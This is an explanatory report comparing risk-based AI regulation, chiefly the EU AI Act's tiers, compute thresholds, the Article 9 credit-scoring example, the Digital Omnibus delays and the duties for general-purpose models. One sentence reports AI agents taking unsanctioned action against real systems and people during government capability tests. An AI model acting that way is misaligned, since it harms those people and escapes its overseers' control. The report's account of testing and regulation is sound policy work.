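# How Countries Regulate AI by Risk: The European Union, the United States, Australia, Singapore and Others Compared

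## What risk-based AI regulation is and which tools governments use

Risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) sets stricter rules for systems that could cause more harm. Few or no duties apply to a spam filter or a computer game, while many apply to software that ranks job applicants. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, puts the vast majority of AI applications in the lowest-risk group in *Risk levels*, its public guide to European Union (EU) law. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on certifying AI systems, says risk-based regulation is now the dominant approach worldwide.

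Fry (2025) argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that scholars and officials do not agree on what makes a regime "risk-based", and that people use the term for any system in which risk analysis and risk categories inform a regulator's decisions. Fry's examples are food safety in the EU and financial supervision in Australia, both outside AI. Because the term is so loose, two governments can both call their rules risk-based and still require very different things of the same company.

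### Likelihood times severity

In its simplest form, risk is a product:

risk = likelihood of harm × severity of harm

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 defines risk similarly, as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity. "Combination" is looser than "product", which is an advantage because a product alone doesn't show whether a harm is likely but minor or unlikely but severe.

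Suppose a billing system makes 10,000 mistakes a year, each costing a customer $100. The expected loss is $1 million a year. A second system has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $10 billion, so its expected loss is also $1 million a year.

The billing mistakes show up in complaints within weeks. A regulator can count them and the company can pay people back, so a duty to correct errors, backed by a fine, will deal with most of the problem. Waiting for evidence doesn't work for the second system, which has a 99% chance of running for a hundred years without a disaster. If the true danger were ten times greater, that chance would still be about 90%, so a good record is little help in telling a tolerable system from one ten times worse. If a disaster does happen, few companies could pay $10 billion, and payment can't undo the deaths. Rules for the second system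 therefore have to work before release to be of much use.

Risk analysts have long had a way around this problem. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treat risk as a list of scenarios, each with its own likelihood and consequence, and Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes it as a probability distribution over outcomes. Under either description, the two systems look completely different. EU product-safety officials address the problem more practically. Their guidelines, excerpted in the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *EU Injury Severity Rating Table*, set four levels of injury severity and allow authorities to put more effort into preventing irreversible harm than temporary discomfort.

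The AI Act takes many of its regulatory tools and much of its vocabulary from product safety law. *Risk*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, gives the definition of risk in the EU's general product safety law, which is nearly identical to the AI Act's. A conformity assessment is the procedure by which a developer shows, before sale, that a product meets legal requirements. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, and the law presumes that a developer who follows it meets the matching legal requirement.

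The fit is imperfect because product inspectors deal mostly with injuries, whereas the AI Act also covers harm to fundamental rights. *Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept* points out that such harm calls for a qualitative judgement, which is hard to fit into a formula. For example, there is no agreed severity score for an unfair job rejection. According to *Bounding the Black Box*, no major framework defines "acceptable" risk in measurable terms or specifies how anyone could verify that a system stays within that limit.

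The idea also has an international source. In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The current text of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls on everyone with an active role in an AI system's life cycle to manage its risks systematically at every phase, according to their role and ability to act. The legal counterpart is a risk management duty, a requirement to identify, estimate, reduce and keep checking a system's risks, and to record having done so. The Recommendation is not binding, but it has been influential. *Global Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Coringrato, 2025) credits the OECD principles with helping to make risk-based governance a norm, and the OECD counts the EU, the United States and the United Nations among the users of its definition of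 an AI system.

### Sorting by use and sorting by capability

Since legislators cannot calculate the risk of every system, they sort systems into groups, and they have two main ways of doing it.

One way to decide which AI systems need stricter rules is to list uses. A system that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or forms part of a medical device is classed as high-risk ("high-impact" in South Korean law) and carries heavier duties, however simple the software. The other way is to assess what a model can do, regardless of how it is used. Governments added this method because of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many tasks and which companies build into many products. People call the most capable of these at any given time frontier models, though each law defines the category differently.

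Regulating AI by a list of uses misses dangers in the model itself. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that training fixes a model's capabilities, every system built on the model inherits them, and no single application reveals them. For instance, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning. A company that later builds an app on the model controls neither. Some dangers also appear before there is any use to regulate. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and two frontier developers reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs.

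Sorting by capability has the opposite problem, because it can miss harmful uses of weaker models. A small statistical model that marks down older job applicants is far less capable than frontier models, but it can still do great damage if enough employers buy it. Heim and Koessler (2024) favour regulating the most powerful models, but they accept in *Training Compute Thresholds* that bias in hiring, education and public services comes largely from the setting in which people apply a model, so it also needs rules on use.

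A country that wants to cover both kinds of harm therefore needs both kinds of rule, and few countries have both. Schwab and colleagues examined nineteen countries without a frontier developer, plus the EU. Seventeen of the twenty had some definition of general-purpose AI, but only the EU and South Korea had rules triggered by a system's capabilities. Prohibitions addressed what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so in practice enforcement begins only after harm has occurred.

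### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Capability is hard to measure, and impossible to measure in a model that does not exist yet. Several laws therefore use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. The standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text from which it learns. As Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research group that tracks AI models, explains, running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again. Two plus four makes six. An example from the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory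 guidelines*, has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

The formula is crude but gives good estimates. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, checked it against a detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. The formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and the detailed count 4.06 × 10²⁵, a gap of about 6%. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only those parameters. The result can also be checked independently by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed they actually reached, which is typically between 20% and 60%.

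Training compute appeals to lawmakers mostly for practical reasons. Heim and Koessler note that developers can estimate it before training begins, because they plan such large expenses in advance, and that cloud providers can verify it without seeing the model's design. Cheating is also hard, since using less compute with a given method generally produces a worse model. Compute also tracks cost, so a high enough threshold exempts universities and small firms. By their 2024 estimate, the chip time for a training run cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million at 10²⁶.

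Compute is a poor measure of risk. It correlates with how well a model predicts text, which correlates with capability, which in turn correlates with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, still call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". The correlation between capability and risk is especially weak, because the danger from a capable model depends on who wants to misuse it and how well everyone else can defend themselves.

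The link between compute and capability has also weakened. Newer models gain much of their ability from extra computation on each answer, which the thresholds do not count because it happens after training. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass may need only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons at greater length. A threshold between those figures would cover only the first model.

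It is also unclear whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Better algorithms yield the same ability from less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But more and more models pass any fixed threshold, so a regulator with a small staff would want to raise it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10²⁶ operations, in February 2025, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Erben and colleagues describe both pressures and suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year.

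These objections still leave a modest role for compute. Heim and Koessler recommend using it as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and using tests of the model itself to decide which safeguards it needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends the same.

### From guidance to approval before release

Once a government has identified the AI systems it considers risky, its options range from advising their developers to banning their release. Guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, is the lightest tool, and companies may ignore it. Technical standards are more specific, so an auditor can check whether a company follows them. The next tools are voluntary agreements and voluntary assurance schemes, both of which a company can leave. In an agreement, a company might promise a government early access to a new model.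 In an assurance scheme, a company has its AI tested, verified or certified to earn trust.

Disclosure duties are the least strict of the legally binding tools. A law might require a frontier developer to publish its safety framework, a document stating which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger level. The company still decides whether to release the model. Risk management duties are stricter because they govern what the company does as well as what it discloses. The strictest tool is approval before release, which requires an authority to agree before a product reaches the public. It is the only tool that can reliably prevent the $10 billion disaster in the earlier example, but it also delays the largest number of harmless products and requires the most skill from officials.

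Most governments outside the United States and China have relied on lighter regulatory tools. Only 22% of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped are in binding law. Cullen International, a regulatory research firm, compared fourteen jurisdictions. Four had adopted or proposed comprehensive AI legislation, five had binding AI duties in other laws, and four had only voluntary schemes. The remaining one, the United States, had no comprehensive federal law but a growing set of state laws. Whether rules are binding also does not determine who supervises AI. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) compares eight jurisdictions and reports that the United Kingdom relies on its existing sector regulators, while Japan and Singapore make extensive use of coordination and industry guidance.

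ISO/IEC 42001, a joint standard from two international standards bodies, ISO/IEC (2023), appears in many countries. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines with which an organisation controls the AI it builds or uses. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against it, and a companion standard from ISO/IEC (2025) sets requirements for those auditors. ISO/IEC 42001 is now also a European standard, which the Slovenian standards body SIST (2026) published in May 2026, but that alone does not give it the legal effect of a harmonised standard. Certification covers the organisation's management system rather than its products, so a certified company can still sell a biased hiring tool.

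### Who carries the duty and who does the testing

A developer, which EU law calls a "provider", builds an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a bank or an employer. Someone who chats with a model at home is neither. Often more than two companies are involved. One trains a general-purpose model, a second builds a recruitment tool on it, and a third uses the tool to reject an applicant. The first knows the training data and the third knows the applicants, but neither can see the whole risk. Many laws are vague about where in this chain they apply. Of the 52 definitions of general-purpose AI that Schwab and colleagues collected, half describe a model, only four describe a complete system in the EU's sense, and many of the others don't specify.

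Testing similarly differs by who carries it out. In a self-assessment, the developer tests its own product, which is quick and draws on the best knowledge of the system, but the developer benefits from a pass. In an independent evaluation, another body does the testing. How much that helps depends on whether the evaluator gets real access to the system and whether the developer can hire a more lenient one next time. In government testing, a public body runs the tests, and it may have access to classified knowledge, for example about weapons, that private testers lack.

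Almost all the public AI evaluation bodies in the Schwab sample lacked the power to act on their findings. At the end of July 2026, the EU was the only jurisdiction in the sample that legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

Rules this varied can be compared only by asking the same four questions about each. The first is what triggers a duty, which could be a use, a capability, an amount of compute or a public launch. The second is what the company must then do, and the third is who tests the system and when. The fourth is what follows a breach, whether a fine, an order to withdraw the product, a lawsuit or nothing. Strong requirements on the company can achieve little if a rule is weak on the other three questions. For example, fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions in the same sample require the results to be sent to a named authority. Under the rest,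 a company can neglect the assessment or do it badly without any outsider being able to notice.

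## European Union: duties for high-risk AI systems

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes it on its overview page *AI Act* as the world's first comprehensive legal framework on AI. The law also covers foreign companies if they sell AI systems in the EU or if people there use their systems' output.

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed those dates to December 2027 and August 2028. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the amended wording.

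### The four tiers

The Act places nine banned practices at the top of its risk scale. They include social scoring, inferring people's emotions at work or school, and scraping the internet for faces to build a recognition database. Some bans have exceptions. For example, police may use live face recognition in a public place to search for an abducted child, but they normally need permission from a court or an independent authority first.

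The Omnibus added the ninth ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer breaks it by selling a tool meant for that purpose, or a general image generator that foreseeably produces such images and lacks adequate safeguards. The Act mostly sorts systems by use, but this ban also depends on what a system can do.

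High-risk systems are the next tier. The tier below carries only duties to inform people, set out in Article 50. Developers must ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, though developers of generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the marking. The tiers can overlap. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and must also identify itself as AI.

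The Act requires almost nothing of other AI systems, such as spam filters. Companies must still support their staff's "AI literacy", though the Omnibus softened this duty, which used to call for a sufficient level of literacy. A separate chapter sets duties for general-purpose models.

### Two routes into the high-risk tier

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Under Article 6(1), the system must be a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, including those on medical devices, lifts and toys. The product must also be of a kind that needs an outside assessment before sale. AI that guides a surgical robot typically qualifies. Software that only shortens the wait for a lift does not, because the Omnibus excludes components that merely improve performance or convenience, unless their failure would endanger someone. Little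 of the Act applies directly to cars, aircraft and trains, but officials must take its requirements into account when they write the rules for those sectors.

A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed under each area count. Under essential services, for example, scoring a person's creditworthiness is high-risk but detecting financial fraud is not. The Commission can add uses within the eight areas, but it must consider factors such as how many people a system could harm, whether they can avoid it and whether the harm is reversible.

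Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. Software that sorts loan applications by product type might qualify. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so a credit-scoring tool can't qualify.

The developer decides whether its system qualifies. Before release, it must write down its reasoning and register the system in a public EU database, but authorities see the reasoning only if they ask. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarises a joint analysis by European civil society groups, reports that the Commission had proposed dropping the registration duty. Lawmakers kept it but cut the information that developers must enter. Having less information makes it harder for outsiders to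 spot a wrong self-classification, and a company that classifies its system as not high-risk avoids all the duties below.

### A credit-scoring tool under Article 9

Suppose a software company sells banks a tool that estimates the chance that a credit applicant will default, and a bank turns down anyone whose estimated chance is above, say, 20%. Article 9 requires the company to run a risk management process for as long as the tool is in use, and to repeat its steps regularly.

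The company first identifies the known and foreseeable risks that the tool poses to health, safety and fundamental rights when banks use it as intended. The obvious risk is that the tool will turn down people who would have repaid, and will do so more often in some ethnic groups than in others.

Next it estimates how serious each risk is, in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, such as a landlord using the scores to choose tenants. The company must test the tool before release, against measures and thresholds that it has set in advance. Suppose it sets three limits:

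- The tool may wrongly reject at most 10% of creditworthy people in either group.
- The two groups' rates may differ by at most 4 percentage points.
- The tool may approve at most 35% of the people who go on to default.

The company runs the tool on the records of 10,000 past borrowers, 8,000 from the ethnic majority and 2,000 from a minority. In both groups, 90% repaid. Among borrowers who repaid, the tool would have rejected 8% of those in the majority and 18% of those in the minority, so it fails the test. The gap arises because the tool treats a longer credit history as a sign of reliability, and minority borrowers have shorter histories on average.

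Article 9 then requires the company to address the risk, in order of preference, by reducing it through design as far as technically feasible, putting controls around what remains, and giving deployers information and, if necessary, training. The company tries two design changes.

| Version of the tool | Good borrowers rejected, majority | Good borrowers rejected, minority | Gap | Defaulters approved |
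|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 20% cut-off | 8% | 18% | 10 points | 30% |
| Original, 25% cut-off | 5% | 12% | 7 points | 42% |
| Retrained with rent records, 20% cut-off | 7% | 10% | 3 points | 29% |
| Limit set in advance | 10% | 10% | 4 points | 35% |

Raising the cut-off helps good borrowers in both groups, but the gap stays too wide and too many defaulters get loans. Retraining with rent records works better, because they give people with short credit histories another way to show that they pay on time. A separate cut-off for each ethnic group could close the gap completely, but it would risk breaching EU law against race discrimination.

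The retrained tool still rejects 180 of the 1,800 good borrowers in the minority. At the majority's rate it would reject 126, so the remaining gap accounts for 54 rejections. The company could reduce that number further with a control, such as having a loan officer review every rejected applicant with a short credit history.

Under Article 9(5), the risk that remains must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act gives no number for this, and in practice the company does the judging. The company also chose the limits, and the same tool would have failed if it had allowed a gap of only 2 points. *Bounding the Black Box* found this weakness in every major framework.

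After release, the developer must continue this process by collecting data on how the tool performs at real banks and looking for risks it missed. But Article 9 covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or by giving adequate technical information, so it does not cover a bank's decision to lend less in poor districts.

### Articles 10 to 15: data, records, oversight and accuracy

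Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also check the data for bias and gaps. The 10,000 records above have a serious gap because they come only from people who got a loan. Nobody knows how many rejected applicants would have repaid, so the true rate of wrongful rejection could well be higher than the test shows.

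The company needs to know borrowers' ethnicity to check for ethnic bias, but EU data protection law treats this information as especially sensitive. Article 4a lets developers use such data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. They must restrict access to it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers and to developers of systems that are not high-risk. AlgorithmWatch fears that the change will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development, but a company without data on ethnicity would have had trouble finding the 10-point gap.

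Article 11 requires technical documentation that shows how the system meets the requirements. The developer must finish it before release, keep it up to date and retain it for ten years. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. Developers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a rejected applicant complains, those logs could help an investigator work out what happened.

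Article 13 covers the instructions for the bank, which must state the tool's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it becomes risky. They must also give its performance for particular groups "when appropriate". A careful developer would therefore tell the bank about the 7% and the 10%, but a less careful one could argue that "when appropriate" doesn't require it.

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. A loan officer who sees only the word "reject" can do little of this, so the tool might also show which factors lowered the score. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, two qualified people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts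 on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Finally, Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, again without giving a figure. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must also eliminate feedback loops, in which its outputs bias the data it later learns from, or reduce them as far as possible. For example, a credit tool that retrains on its own approvals gets no repayment data on the good borrowers it rejected, so it can keep repeating an early mistake.

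### What the bank has to do

The bank is the deployer, and its duties are lighter. Article 26 requires it to follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and make sure the data it feeds into the tool is relevant and representative. It must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk AI system in decisions about them. It must also monitor the tool, and if it has reason to think normal use is creating a risk, it must stop using the tool and inform the developer and the authorities. Banks that comply with EU rules on internal governance automatically satisfy the general monitoring duty.

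Before first using the tool, the bank must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The assessment describes where in the lending process the bank will use the tool, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected and what could harm them. It also covers how staff will oversee the tool and what the bank will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

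This assessment can catch problems that the developer's tests miss. In the test data, 20% of borrowers came from the minority, and the retrained tool wrongly rejected 7.6% of good borrowers overall. At a bank where the minority makes up 40% of applicants, the tool would wrongly reject 8.2% of good borrowers if each group's error rate stayed the same, and almost half of the people wrongly rejected would belong to the minority.

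The bank must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. This is more than most risk-assessment rules elsewhere require, but the bank doesn't have to wait for approval. Article 27 covers only a few kinds of private company: those that provide public services, and those that use AI for credit scoring or to assess and price life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to screen CVs would usually not be covered.

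A deployer can also have the developer's duties. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring tool is both developer and deployer. Under Article 25, a bank that buys a tool and puts its own name on it, or substantially modifies it, takes over the developer's duties. So does a company that turns a general chatbot into a high-risk system. The original developer must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out such uses.

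### Who checks a system before release

Every high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. The developer then signs a declaration that the system meets the requirements and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. Most systems on the Annex III list also go into the EU database.

For seven of the eight Annex III areas, the developer carries out the assessment itself. No outside body checks a credit-scoring tool before banks start using it, even though a wrong score can lead a bank to refuse someone a mortgage. Article 43 lets the Commission require outside assessment, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough assessors.

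The exception is biometric systems, whose developers may do their own assessment only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or any "common specifications" issued by the Commission. Otherwise, a notified body, an organisation designated by a national authority, must do the assessment. Products such as medical devices follow the procedure in their own safety law, which now includes the AI Act's requirements. Some of those laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

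Certificates from notified bodies last up to five years for products and up to four for biometric systems. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the developer planned and documented in the original assessment do not. This matters because many AI systems change after release.

The law presumes that a developer who follows harmonised standards complies, so the credit-scoring company would no longer need to defend its own idea of "appropriate" accuracy. For biometric systems and some products, the standards also allow developers to assess their own compliance, so a lack of standards affects them much more severely.

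The standards for high-risk AI systems are very late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

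Developers who want an official opinion before releasing a system can apply to a regulatory sandbox, where they develop and test it under an authority's supervision. The Omnibus gave member states until August 2027 to have a sandbox running, a year longer than before. Participants who follow the agreed plan in good faith are protected from fines but remain liable for any harm they cause.

### Fines and costs

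Article 99 sets the maximum fines. The limit is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities misleading information. For large companies the higher figure applies, so a bank with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for breaking its duties as a deployer. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, and the Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger firms, except for banned practices. Authorities can also order a company to withdraw or recall a system, which may harm a firm with a single product more than a fine would.

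When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs equal roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. Deployers would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

Those figures exclude the quality management system that Article 17 requires, a set of written procedures for design, testing, data and incident reporting. The study behind the Commission's estimates put the cost of a new system at €193,000 to €330,000. A large bank or a maker of medical devices already has something similar, but a start-up may not. For a small developer with a turnover of €5 million, the maximum fine for most breaches is €150,000, less than the study's lowest estimate for a new system. Fines alone give such a company little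 reason to comply. The Omnibus lets more small firms set up a simplified system, which narrows the gap between the cost and the fine.

All these estimates predate the final law, and nobody has real data because the duties have not started.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the policy scholar Philip Haynes writes that large technology companies lobbied for simpler rules and more time under the Act, and that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, complained that too much regulation was holding back industrial AI. Negotiators missed their target of late April 2026 because they disagreed about the list of products in Annex I, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament and the member states then approved the text in June, and it appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 24 July.

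The Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the start of the high-risk duties by sixteen months for the uses in Annex III, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for the products in Annex I, to 2 August 2028. It did not change the list of high-risk uses or the wording of Articles 9 and 12 to 15, so the duties in the credit-scoring example are almost the same as before.

The changes for products are larger. Industrial machinery moved to the part of Annex I that also contains cars and aircraft, so most of the Act no longer applies to it directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. It must also specify where other product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act does, and may remove the overlapping duties in those cases. AlgorithmWatch objects that machinery law deals with physical safety and was never meant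 to cover, for example, a system that sets the pace of factory work.

The exemption for systems already on the market may matter more than the new dates. The duties apply to these systems only if their design changes significantly after the start date. The Omnibus clarifies that one unit sold before then exempts all later units of the same type and model. If the credit-scoring company makes its first sale in November 2027 and does not significantly change the design, it can keep selling the tool for years without following Articles 9 to 15. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. Each month of delay therefore increases the number of exempt systems, and developers now have a reason to release early and change little afterwards.

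### Whether the delay was justified

Lawmakers attributed the postponement to delays in the standards and in setting up the national authorities and assessment bodies that the Act depends on. Without these, they argued, compliance would cost more than it should and countries would interpret the same wording differently. Banks welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

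Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, published on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog in September 2026, that the delay solves very little because the Act's problems lie in its design. She writes that the Omnibus "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain". The same standards are meant to serve hospitals, police forces and schools, so a standard that works in one setting may be close to meaningless in another. Few notified bodies are qualified under several product laws at once. In her view, the Act asks too much of developers of high-risk systems, and its complicated rules favour companies with money and lawyers without better protecting anyone's rights.

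Part of the problem Raposo describes is timing, since the first of the missing standards was published a month after her essay. Her point about general standards is harder to answer. No single document can specify an acceptable error rate for both a loan decision and a cancer scan, and the credit-scoring company would probably still have to choose its own limits. But this shows that the Act is vague, not that it demands too much. To support that second claim, Raposo would need evidence on costs, and she offers none. The lawmakers offered none either, writing that the burden was "heavier than expected" without giving a figure.

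The case for delaying the duties is strong for biometric systems and some products, whose developers can't assess themselves without standards or common specifications and would have had to queue for a small number of notified bodies. The case is much weaker for credit scoring. Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that standards are voluntary and that companies can show compliance in other ways. She writes that the Act legally requires an enforcement structure in each member state, and she considers governments' delays in setting these up the bigger problem. On her account, those delays helped to postpone the high-risk duties.

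AlgorithmWatch and its partners see the delay mainly as a loss of protection, because companies and governments already use these systems in workplaces, welfare offices and policing. In the credit-scoring example, the original tool wrongly rejected 324 good borrowers from the minority, 144 more than the retrained one. If a bank had the same mix of applicants each year, sixteen months of delay would mean about 190 more people wrongly refused a loan, assuming the developer would not have fixed the problem without being required to. Discrimination and data protection law still apply in the meantime, but a rejected applicant is unlikely to discover a 10-point gap that no one was obliged to measure.

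A narrower delay would have been easier to defend. Lawmakers could have postponed the duties only where a missing standard forces developers to use a notified body, and let the rest start on the original dates. A company doesn't need a European standard to test its tool on two groups of borrowers and record the result. Enforcement would have been uneven at first, but developers would not have had an extra year or more to secure a lasting exemption for new systems.

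The new dates do not depend on whether the standards are ready, so the duties for Annex III systems will start in December 2027 regardless. Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt common specifications as a fallback when the standards bodies miss their deadlines and no standard is likely within a reasonable time.

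## European Union: duties for general-purpose AI models

Developers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, while most duties for high-risk systems will not start until December 2027. The Commission could not enforce the developers' duties until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to investigate developers, order changes and impose fines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. The Commission's AI Office handles enforcement.

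### Why a law about uses has a chapter on models

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by use. ChatGPT, which was not limited to one use, came out in November 2022, while Parliament and the member states were still working on the text. Teichmann, in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, writes that the versatility of general-purpose models makes it hard to decide who is accountable.

No single company in the chain can see the whole risk, so lawmakers gave the model's developer a separate set of duties. Uuk argues in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* that the EU changed the text before adopting it, so he rejects the common criticism that ChatGPT showed the law to be obsolete. He adds that enforcement will show whether the change was enough.

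### Duties for every general-purpose model

Article 53 sets four duties for developers that offer a general-purpose model in the EU. The first two require developers to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. A firm that builds a CV-screening tool on someone else's model needs this information for its own documentation under Article 11.

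Developers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. They must publish a summary of the training content using the AI Office's template. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission considers that these duties apply from the start of the main training run.

Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows that free, open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties but not from the copyright policy or the training-data summary. The summary is still useful for these models because inspecting a downloaded model reveals little about its training data. Open-source models lose the exemption if they pose a systemic risk.

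### When a model poses a systemic risk

The Act's heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations by the standard estimate, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption, but must argue from the model's specific characteristics, according to WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

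The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its benchmark results, its training data and how many people use it. The smaller model in the example could have the same duties as the larger one if it performed as well as the market leaders. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of Parliament, and Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* describes the procedure.

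The definition moves with the most advanced models, but the threshold stays the same until someone changes it. The experts who drafted the EU's guidance on systemic risk assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have these duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, give developers a fast way to contest the presumption and consider measures other than compute.

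### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

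Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, gives far more detail. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, deal with Article 53. The third, on safety and security, deals with Article 55 and sets out a series of commitments (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

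### A model with hacking skills under the Code

A developer preparing to release a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws must finalise a safety framework at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

The developer then identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios for each risk it identifies. In one scenario, a criminal gang without expert hackers uses the model to shut down hospital computers.

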